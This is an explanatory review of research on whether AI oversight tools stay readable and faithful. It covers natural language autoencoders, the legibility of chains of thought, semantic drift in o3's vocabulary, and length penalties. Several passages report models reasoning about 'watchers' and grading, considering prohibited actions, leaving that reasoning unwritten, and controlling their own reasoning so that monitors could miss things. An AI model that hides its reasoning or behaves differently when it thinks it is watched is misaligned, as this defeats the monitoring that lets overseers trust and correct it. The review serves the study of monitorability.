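Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link between the state and the behaviour. But they point out that the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning toward certain outputs, and that the edit would have the same effect in each case. So the experiment supports the words "even numbers" and "rewarded" more than a description of what Claude believes.

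The descriptions have also led people to facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools.

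Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information the model doesn't give when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B for facts such as the native language of an essay's author, using 32 different wordings. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read the descriptions of its activations than when it read the essay. The descriptions clearly carry real information, but the model could be picking up a general impression from several descriptions in which many individual statements are wrong.

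### How many of the claims are true?

Many of the individual statements are indeed wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into separate claims about the text that Opus was reading, then judge each one against that text. General claims did much better than specific ones:

| Type of claim | Example | Judged true | Not judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
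| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% | 36% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a figure called Jungjong | 28% | 72% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% | 76% |

The false claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a well-known source on Korean history that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm anything important by another method.

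Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, though one might expect the reward to reduce it, because a claim that doesn't match the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but losing a false claim related to the subject hurt more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reward favours claims that are close to the subject, and that true claims do better only because they tend to be the closest.

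*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks separately whether each claim is true of the source and whether reversing it makes the reconstruction worse. A false claim can pass the second check because the reconstructor may depend on its wording. Each edit should change only the target claim, because changing more can make the reconstructor's dependence on that claim look several times larger than it is.

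### Starting from false descriptions

If the warm start keeps the text in English, it might also determine what the text claims. One team tested this in 2026 by training several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the simplest experiment, every description used for the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add this sentence reliably to its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the run.

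The team then tried a sentiment that was harder to cut out, asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 iterations, only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end of training, two descriptions in a thousand still mentioned it, but neither showed any affection for it, and one was about Carthage College.

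These results fit the hypothesis well. A sentence repeated in every description gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation and takes up tokens that could carry some. Metaphors about merchants waste tokens too. The 150-token limit therefore created an incentive to remove both during training.

For the last experiment, the team asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. One text advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts for plausibility, which here meant being true of the text, with partial credit allowed.

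| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims slightly more plausible, but it reduced the share of plausible claims from the normal autoencoder from 21% to 7.6%. In both cases, readable text that was mostly false carried most of the information in the activations.

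So compression removed the padding but did not correct false claims. The sentence about Carthage disappeared because it was the same for every activation. A false claim can survive if it varies with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn what it tends to go with. If texts about textile workshops regularly produce claims about Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor can use "Portuguese fishing villages" as a signal for textile workshops. Training rewards replacing it with the truth only if the truth takes fewer tokens or gives a better estimate.

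Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the relabelling argument applies here too, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a human reader takes them to mean.

The team offered two explanations for how false text could work so well. One is that a few true fragments carry most of the useful information. Even when Claude made things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph of a description, which deals with this last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs had little effect. In a side experiment, an autoencoder trained using only Claude's final paragraphs reached 0.67 in 540 iterations, compared with about 780 for the full runs.

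The other explanation is that the false claims form a code. They may be wrong in regular ways that depend on the original text, and the reconstructor may learn the pattern. The team compares this with subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences from another model also picks up that model's favourite animal.

The side experiment makes the first explanation the more likely one for most of the score. But if the other paragraphs contribute so little, it is unclear why training didn't remove them, as it removed the sentence about Carthage. They may contribute just enough to be kept, or the KL penalty may preserve the three-paragraph format. In either case, most of the claims a reader sees have little to do with why the reconstruction works.

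A code made of false claims would also be hard to catch with the tests for hidden encoding, which can detect information hidden in the choice of words but can't show that the words are true. "Portuguese fishing villages" keeps its meaning when someone paraphrases it or translates it into French, so the reconstructor could still use it.

This experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in the set-up it copied, which had reached 0.75. Larger models may do better. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more true claims than any in this experiment, although it explained less of the variance (0.61 compared with 0.70). That is encouraging for using autoencoders on large models, but it is further evidence that good reconstruction and true descriptions don't reliably go together. Claims also counted as "plausible" if they were true of the text Qwen was reading,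 so a plausible claim could still be wrong about what Qwen was computing.

### Picking out a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld think the trouble is that a reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out one activation from the others, not an account of what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists words a state is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to locate the state, the claim adds nothing to the reconstruction. Deleting it, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the change in wording altered the reconstructed activation.

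Denamganaï tested whether real descriptions have this weakness, using the public autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of nearly 100 conversations, a language model wrote short, true accounts of details such as the topic or the user's requests. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. Another model read the autoencoder's description and chose the account that the description supported.

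The judge might be able to spot the altered accounts by their wording alone, so Denamganaï also ran the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations. For Qwen, the judge ranked the true account above an altered one 56.3% of the time with the wrong description and 61.5% with the right one. The right description closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score ((61.5 − 56.3)/(100 − 56.3)). For Gemma, it closed about 25%. The transcript of the conversation closed nearly all of the gap.

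The descriptions did much better when the false accounts came from different conversations, closing about 73% of the gap for Qwen. They usually let a reader tell which conversation the activation came from, but helped little in judging whether a particular claim about that conversation was true.

Some of the detail may have been missing from the activation given to the verbaliser. Denamganaï recorded only one activation near the end of each conversation, and a simple probe couldn't recover much of the detail from it either. In a further test, the activation did contain the relevant information. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt, and a probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. But the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and models that read them could recover little of that information.

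A private code doesn't seem to explain the failure. Denamganaï ran Gemma's reconstructor on descriptions written for Qwen, and it separated true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor, though neither did it well. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage on Gemma's descriptions when the true accounts kept their original wording, so that pair may have developed some conventions of its own. The comparison did not include the autoencoder with the false warm start, which would be the most likely to have such conventions.

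### More training, or a reward for truth

More training to carry information does not always make text more useful to people. Bazzani and Mossing tracked autoencoders for Qwen3-8B over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. In the first 100, the descriptions improved on every test. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book and the method the model had used on a mathematics problem.

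Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. For example, a verbaliser could score very well by repeating the original text word for word, and a reader would learn nothing about how the model had processed it. In this set-up, at least, the early gains in usefulness didn't continue as the text became better at carrying the activation.

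After the normal training, the researchers also tried rewarding truth directly for 50 iterations. Another model checked claims against the original text, with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate and did about as well as before on most other tests, but they became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

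When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A verbaliser can avoid penalties by claiming very little, as in Denamganaï's example "The model is processing text", which is true of every activation. The checker can also assess only claims about the text, which people could read for themselves, so it cannot verify claims about what the model is planning, the kind an overseer most needs to be true.

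## How readable is the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning?

Autoencoders are a research tool. The most important text for oversight is the chain of thought that models write while they do real work. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward readability, and some models' reasoning has become strange. OpenAI has published passages that its own researchers found hard to interpret. But other capable models still write something close to ordinary English, and one of the best-known reports of gibberish was probably due largely to a badly run copy of a model.

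### How researchers score legibility

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists several measures from earlier work. Some researchers asked people whether they could interpret the reasoning. Others asked an AI judge whether a person could follow it, or told the judge to look for meaningless text. A third group tested whether a weaker model could use the text to catch wrong answers.

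Human readers are the obvious standard, but there is too much text for them to read. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning, and some models averaged more than 4,000 tokens per piece. An AI judge can read all of it, but it isn't a typical reader. It may understand a Chinese word or technical shorthand that most people wouldn't, and it may give a low score to reasoning that is readable but hard to follow.

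Researchers can check readability without a judge by counting words that are far more common in a model's reasoning than on the web, or characters outside the Latin alphabet. These counts detect odd words but miss ordinary words used with new meanings. They also flag foreign words that fit the sentence.

Giving the text to a weaker model tests whether the text is useful, regardless of how it looks. But the weaker model can do well only because the text states the answer, and text that helps a model may not be readable to a person. None of these methods can show whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

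### The disputed scores for DeepSeek-R1

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), the best-known study to use an AI judge, covers 14 models. Three open models stood out, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ. Their reasoning often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, but their final answers were coherent. The reasoning of Claude models was notably more legible.

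GPT-4o scored the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Jose also found that larger models tended to write less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way, and that harder questions made the reasoning less legible. If harder questions do have this effect, monitoring works worst on the problems where a model most needs to write out its reasoning.

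But R1's score depended on which company ran it. Anyone can download R1, and many companies sell access to their own copies. Jose used a service that passes requests on to these companies, and it sent all the R1 requests to one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with a different company, Novita, and described the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both runs used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond without their multiple-choice options, three attempts at each question, and GPT-4o as the judge.

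| R1 run by | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct.) Novita's copy was easier to read and better at the questions. The difference was largest where Targon's copy had written the worst gibberish. On questions where Targon's reasoning averaged a score of 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The most likely explanation is that a fault in Targon's set-up damaged both the reasoning and the answers. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare either copy with an official one.

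Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Other readers had also told Jose that the judge gave bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jose thought the results for the Qwen models, including QwQ, were probably less sensitive to the choice of company, but wasn't confident.

So the published score for R1 is best ignored, and the effect of difficulty needs testing again with reliable copies. When Jose cut reasoning off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable part helped the models. Jose still considers this finding interesting. In another test in the paper, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legible reasoning was barely more likely overall to end in a correct answer.

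### The vocabulary of o3

The strangest samples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 come from OpenAI and the researchers it worked with, so a bad copy can't explain them. A commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about odd reasoning text, quotes a typical phrase: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions."

Readers have worked out some of the vocabulary. According to Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, "watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage, and "cunning" means getting around a constraint. "Overshadows" and "illusions" seem to mean different things in different places, and everyone who has tried to interpret some of the combinations has failed.

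OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, includes samples from a version of o3 that had not yet had any safety training. In one test, the model considered using code even though the instructions prohibited it, and wrote of whoever might be checking, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In another test, it wrote, "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". The general idea in both cases is clearly that somebody may be checking or scoring what the model does, but the meaning of "makes illusions" is unclear.

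These strange words are also common. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a paper on scheming. According to a commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours*, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the reasoning from that paper as in ordinary web text. At that ratio, a word that normally turns up once in ten million words would turn up about once in 170. The same commenter points out that the odd words were more common when the model answered GPQA science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they aren't just a reaction to being tested for deception. But a ratio can be this large because a word is rare elsewhere, and it doesn't measure what share of the reasoning a person would fail to understand.

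A reader who takes the word "Redwood" literally can be misled without noticing anything odd. The word appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens, and across five of OpenAI's tests it was more frequent than "OpenAI". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in a test but wrongly named Redwood Research as the tester. OpenAI suggests that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

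OpenAI also tracked how the model's use of some words changed during training. Early on, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the story in the prompt, such as a system that might be monitoring or grading it. This kind of semantic drift is easy to miss because the words are familiar. Readers can tell that they don't understand "disclaim disclaim", but they may not notice that "scoreboard" is being used differently. Word counts also quickly pick out "disclaim" and "illusions", whereas the researchers needed extensive manual review to find the three words whose use had drifted.

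By the end of this stage of training, even when OpenAI's researchers understood the words, they found it difficult in some scenarios to tell whether the model thought it was in a test or in training. In one sample, it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while guessing how its answer would be scored. When the model did something it shouldn't have, the researchers couldn't read the reason directly from its chain of thought.

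### OpenAI's later models

It is hard to tell how much of this persisted in later models, because OpenAI has published few full samples of their reasoning. Andresen describes GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more legible. A commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours* is less convinced, because METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look much like o3's and include "illusions" and another recurring word, "marinade". Two samples from GPT-5.2, too few to settle the matter, had none of the strange words, though the commenter thought their style was still similar.

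There are firmer numbers for foreign words. The commenter quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which gives Apollo's measurements of how many reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script:

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens | Per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex is more than 30 times that of either earlier model. Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense in their otherwise English sentences, so someone who knew both languages could presumably follow many of them. The words were more frequent when the reasoning broke down into repetitive loops. The measure excludes languages that use the Latin alphabet, so a Spanish or Vietnamese word wouldn't count.

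GPT-5.3-Codex, the newer model, clearly did worse than o3 on one measure of legibility, but it was not necessarily harder to read. The two models may be odd in different ways, and a dictionary can explain a Chinese word but not a phrase like "makes illusions".

### Anthropic's newer models

Claude models have usually been the example of readable reasoning, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes their reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret than that of prior models", with more jargon and difficult language. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and they were the most capable Anthropic had trained when it released them in June 2026. The *System Card* compares their reasoning text with that of earlier Claude models, so it could be noticeably harder to read than before and still be far more readable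 than o3's.

The same system card reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates and didn't always write this reasoning down. Even a reader who understood all the jargon would miss the unwritten part.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised a different concern. It reported that the model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model with this control could write reasoning that is pleasant to read but omits whatever a monitor is looking for, and still score highly on every measure of legibility.

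### Can a weaker model follow the reasoning?

Roytburg and colleagues wanted a measure that would give a low score to reasoning that is tidy but skips steps. They tested 12 open models on three sets of problems: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and logic puzzles from the American law school admissions test. They then gave the first part of a model's reasoning to a much weaker model and asked it to finish the problem. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which had special training in reasoning.

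They repeated this with longer and longer portions of the text, and called the weak models' average accuracy the transfer utility:

U = (1/n) Σ A(x)

A(x) is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps, and n is the number of points at which the researchers measured it. If weak models solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of problems after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning, U is 50%. If another model's reasoning doesn't help them until the answer appears at the end, their accuracy might be 10%, 10%, 10% and 90% at the same points, and U would be 30%.

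Here are the results for seven of the 12 models. In both rankings, 1 is best:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weak models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

More accurate models were only somewhat worse at helping weak ones (a correlation of −0.39). According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, but Kimi and R1 were also among the four most accurate, and they came first and third. Longer reasoning was generally more helpful, and this correlation was stronger (0.68). OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and Gemma-3-12B averaged 686.

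The ranking stayed broadly similar when the researchers used only the portions before the correct answer first appeared, so copying a stated answer doesn't explain most of the ranking.

R1 and QwQ did well here, though Jose's judge had found their reasoning often illegible. The discrepancy may be due to Targon for R1, and for QwQ it may be partly because the two methods measure different things. Reasoning can contain stray nonsense and still spell out every step, and a weak model may get more from it than from a neat summary that leaves out half the steps.

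Reasoning that helps weak models also seems easier for them to check, at least in mathematics. When Phi-3-Mini checked mathematical reasoning for errors, it raised fewer false alarms about reasoning from models with higher transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90 when the researchers had inserted the errors). On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest this is because a weak model can recheck arithmetic but can't work out a chemistry fact it never learned.

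The results for GPT-OSS-120B show how much this could matter for oversight. Phi-3-Mini scored 0.832 out of 1 at spotting errors that the researchers had inserted into GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, but only 0.470 at spotting errors GPT-OSS-120B had made itself. It scored 0.630 at spotting the errors made by GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller and less accurate. The models' own errors came from different problems, so difficulty could explain some of this gap.

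The study didn't involve human readers. It also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning.

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, while the weaker model learns to reject wrong ones, including some written to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training made the strong model's solutions easier for people to read but somewhat less accurate. They studied the solutions a model presents rather than the notes it makes for itself, and they used an earlier generation of models. Even so, the result suggests that rewarding readability during training can improve it, and that developers may have to give up some accuracy in return.

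### Dense prose in ordinary replies

People have also complained that models' ordinary replies are getting harder to read. This is more surprising, since replies are for users. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for constructions that are known to slow readers down:

- **Things acting like people**, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."
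- **Nouns used as verbs**, as in "calendar it".
- **Stacked nouns**, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator".
- **Clauses that drop "that"**, such as "the job you hate".
- **Long gaps between related words**, such as a subject that comes many words before its verb.
- **Rare word combinations**, meaning pairs of words that never occur together in a large collection of text.

They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of which were at or near the frontier, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. They compared these with film subtitles, posts from a question-and-answer site for programmers and others, and essays by American school students. All nine leading models described things as acting like people more often than the human writers did, and used more rare word combinations. Most also put related words further apart, and in conversation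 most stacked nouns and left out "that" more often.

Some of this difficulty could come from the subject matter. To rule that out, Clark and colleagues translated every sentence into Japanese and back, producing a paraphrase with roughly the same content. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so there was usually a plainer way to say the same thing. Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some drop would be likely for any text. But the small Llama models' writing changed much less, which suggests that translation isn't responsible for the whole effect.

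In Olmo, a family of small open models, the excess of rare word combinations was smallest in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and largest in the reasoning version. The reasoning version's text differed from its paraphrases about as much as the leading models' text differed from theirs.

Clark and colleagues counted constructions that slowed readers in earlier experiments, but didn't test how well people understood these texts. They also analysed only the models' replies, not their private reasoning, which could be plainer or denser.

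Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the difference was clearly larger than chance variation. Their results therefore don't point to a steady decline in readability.

### Differences between developers

People who read a lot of chains of thought report that readability varies widely between companies. Andresen wrote, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, that the reasoning of Anthropic's and Google's models was still largely plain English. One commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours* considers o3 uniquely hard to read and OpenAI's models generally stranger than other companies' models. The commenter lists Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi among the more readable families. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and the commenter sees no connection between strangeness and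 capability across companies.

These are impressions, and they are hard to check for closed models. A summary can be readable when the reasoning behind it isn't. Developers rarely say whether they trained the reasoning text directly, so a model's readable reasoning doesn't show what reinforcement learning produces without that intervention.

The claims about open models are easier to test because anyone can run the models and read everything they write. In the Novita run, none of DeepSeek R1's 300 attempts scored above 5, and nostalgebraist skimmed the texts and found none that were illegible in any meaningful sense. However, Andresen notes that DeepSeek's models sometimes switch to Chinese in the middle of a proof.

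## Is the odd text compression, drift or human shorthand?

The Chinese words in DeepSeek's proofs and the strange vocabulary of o3 could have several causes, and the cause affects what is likely to happen next. If models are developing a denser code, their reasoning will probably become harder to read as training continues. If they are copying the way people scribble notes, it may stay about as readable as notes are. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, sorted the possible explanations. Four of them are at the centre of the dispute:

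- **An efficient new code.** Training rewards the model for fitting more thought into fewer tokens, and it leaves English behind because English is wasteful.
- **Semantic drift.** Words slowly change their meaning because nothing holds them in place. The result is no denser than English.
- **Human shorthand.** The model imitates hurried notes, some by bilingual people, from its pretraining data.
- **Leftovers.** Imperfect training strengthens words that happened to be there when an answer was right, and then fails to remove them.

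They predict different things:

| Explanation | Tokens needed, compared with plain English | Same oddities in separate training runs? | Effect of deleting the odd words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient new code | Fewer | Probably not | Accuracy falls |
| Semantic drift | About the same | No | Accuracy falls if the words carry a thought |
| Human shorthand | Fewer or more, as human habits dictate | Mostly | Accuracy may fall |
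| Leftovers | More | No | Little or none |

Of the three explanations, only compression would come from pressure to fit reasoning through a narrow channel. It would also count against the hypothesis that a narrow channel makes reasoning readable, because that same pressure would have made the text unreadable.

### Abbreviations that save nothing

In 2026, 1a3orn looked for an efficient code in the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, an open model. DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. If length penalties push models toward a new code, this model's reasoning should be a good place to find one. 1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. A program can generate these puzzles endlessly, so the model had almost certainly not seen any particular one before.

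The reasoning begins in fairly complete sentences and becomes clipped as it goes on. The model drops verbs, uses "is" and "are" less often, and stops putting spaces after commas. It also shortens the animals' names, writing "Dg" for "dog" and "Fs" for "fish". These changes look like the start of a compressed language.

But a length penalty counts tokens, and the abbreviations don't save any. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one token, as are "Bird" and "Bd". 1a3orn spelled out the abbreviations in a 92-token passage from later in the reasoning, changing nothing else, and the new version took 89 tokens.

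People's notes are full of abbreviations like these because each letter left out saves effort when writing by hand. The model seems to have learned to abbreviate in the same way without saving any effort by it.

The Chinese insertions suggest the same source. Most make sense where they appear, such as 至少 ("at least"). In one case, though, the model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless in context, where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would fit. The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese by sound could easily choose the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from people who do. The error would serve no purpose in a code invented for efficiency.

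This is good evidence about the abbreviations, but not about everything odd in the text. Leaving out a verb does save a token, and 1a3orn's comparison didn't put the verbs back. The length penalty may therefore have made the model terser after all, by encouraging it to write more like someone taking notes. A model that already knows how to write notes can easily shorten its text this way without inventing anything.

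The puzzles also limit the argument because they require little more than keeping track of what came before what. A model working on an open research problem might have more use for new vocabulary. 1a3orn read hundreds of chains of thought from open models, including Ling and GLM, and thought they all imitated human shorthand. This is one reader's impression, and 1a3orn accepts that OpenAI's early reasoning models are odd in a different way.

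Clipped grammar has misled readers before. A commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* noticed that one of OpenAI's models had written "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The commenter took the missing words as a sign that the model had learned to save space, and perhaps as a step toward hidden messages. But people leave out the same words when they write notes to themselves, and the commenter later called part of the comment overstated.

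1a3orn points out that a good essay says far more per word than a typical chain of thought and is still readable. A model under pressure to say more per token could therefore write much denser English before it needed a new language.

### What length penalties do

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) includes a direct test of a length penalty. The model was Llama-3.2-1B, a very small one, and the task was school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each token of text cost 0.005. Subtracting the length cost from the accuracy gives the average reward, leaving aside a separate KL penalty:

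| Training step | Average tokens | Accuracy | Accuracy minus length cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 | 35.6% | 0.209 |

With this length penalty, each additional token lowered the reward as much as losing half a percentage point of accuracy. The model received a higher reward by writing less, even though it got more questions wrong. A denser code would have let it use fewer tokens without losing accuracy, but it didn't learn one.

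The run lasted only fifty steps, and the KL penalty kept the model close to its usual English. The test was also a baseline for a rival method that compresses reasoning into activations, so a more carefully chosen penalty might have done better. Still, leaving out reasoning seems to be an easier response to a length penalty than putting it into a shorter code. The networks in signalling games, which had no English to start from, did shorten their codes under a length penalty.

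An informal comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B also counts against compression. The distribution of tokens in the reasoning model's chains of thought had about 0.7 bits less entropy than in text from the version trained only to follow instructions, whereas an efficient code should have had more entropy. The experimenter considered this weak evidence, because reinforcement learning might first remove decorative variety, which lowers entropy, and only then start compressing the reasoning. Checking that would require many checkpoints from a single training run.

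### The case for drift

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of o3's changing vocabulary, says the concern is that familiar words take on new meanings, and that this happens by default when developers reward only the final answer. Schoen thinks arguments that models don't develop a new language don't address this concern, because nobody expects one to appear from nothing.

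Schoen's main evidence is a shift in how o3 used words such as "watchers" before its safety training. In one test from that stage, o3 reasoned about oversight in a steadily rising share of samples, but its reasoning stayed roughly the same length instead of getting shorter.

One kind of odd text, loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", was far rarer in the early samples, from before safety training, than in the released model. Schoen attributes most of these loops to that training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers, so the training shaped the reasoning text directly.

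The repetitive loops are a very poor form of compression. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to interpret a string of words it often uses, it wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. Schoen agrees that such repetition probably does nothing, but doesn't agree that every odd word is useless. If a model writes that "watchers" might check its work and then behaves differently, the word has a meaning in its reasoning.

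Reinforcement learning can produce both useless words and drifting ones by accident. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets four right. The word "overshadow" appears by chance in three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones. In a common set-up, training makes every token in a right attempt somewhat more likely and every token in a wrong attempt somewhat less likely. "Overshadow" is therefore reinforced three times and discouraged once, although it had no effect on the answers. Another batch might reverse this, but the word's frequency can drift unless a KL penalty or something similar keeps it near its usual level. If the word becomes common, later steps of the reasoning may come to depend on it.

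*Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes how useless text could become permanent. A model may at first need to write out its steps, then learn to find the answer in a single pass. The written steps then no longer make a right answer more likely, so training neither strengthens nor removes them, and the model keeps whatever mixture it was writing when training settled. A length penalty should help remove the leftover steps, much as limiting the autoencoder's descriptions removed the sentence about Carthage.

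1a3orn doubts that drift will last if it brings no benefit, since developers and good training methods should both favour text that works better. One reply is that drift takes no extra effort, because every round of training adjusts how a model uses all its words, whatever the training was for. If the drifted text works as well as English, selecting for text that works better wouldn't remove it.

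### A controlled comparison

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They define drift as the average distance between what people would write and what the model writes:

LD(π) = E[D(P ‖ π)]

P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers for a given prompt, π is the model's distribution, D is the KL divergence between them, and E averages over prompts. Drift is large if the model gives very little probability to texts that people would write.

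Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the answer puts no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers the same. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because its examples stay a fixed distance from human text. The proof makes the relabelling argument precise for chains of thought. Sullivan and Koller are clear that it shows how much drift training permits, without showing that training causes it.

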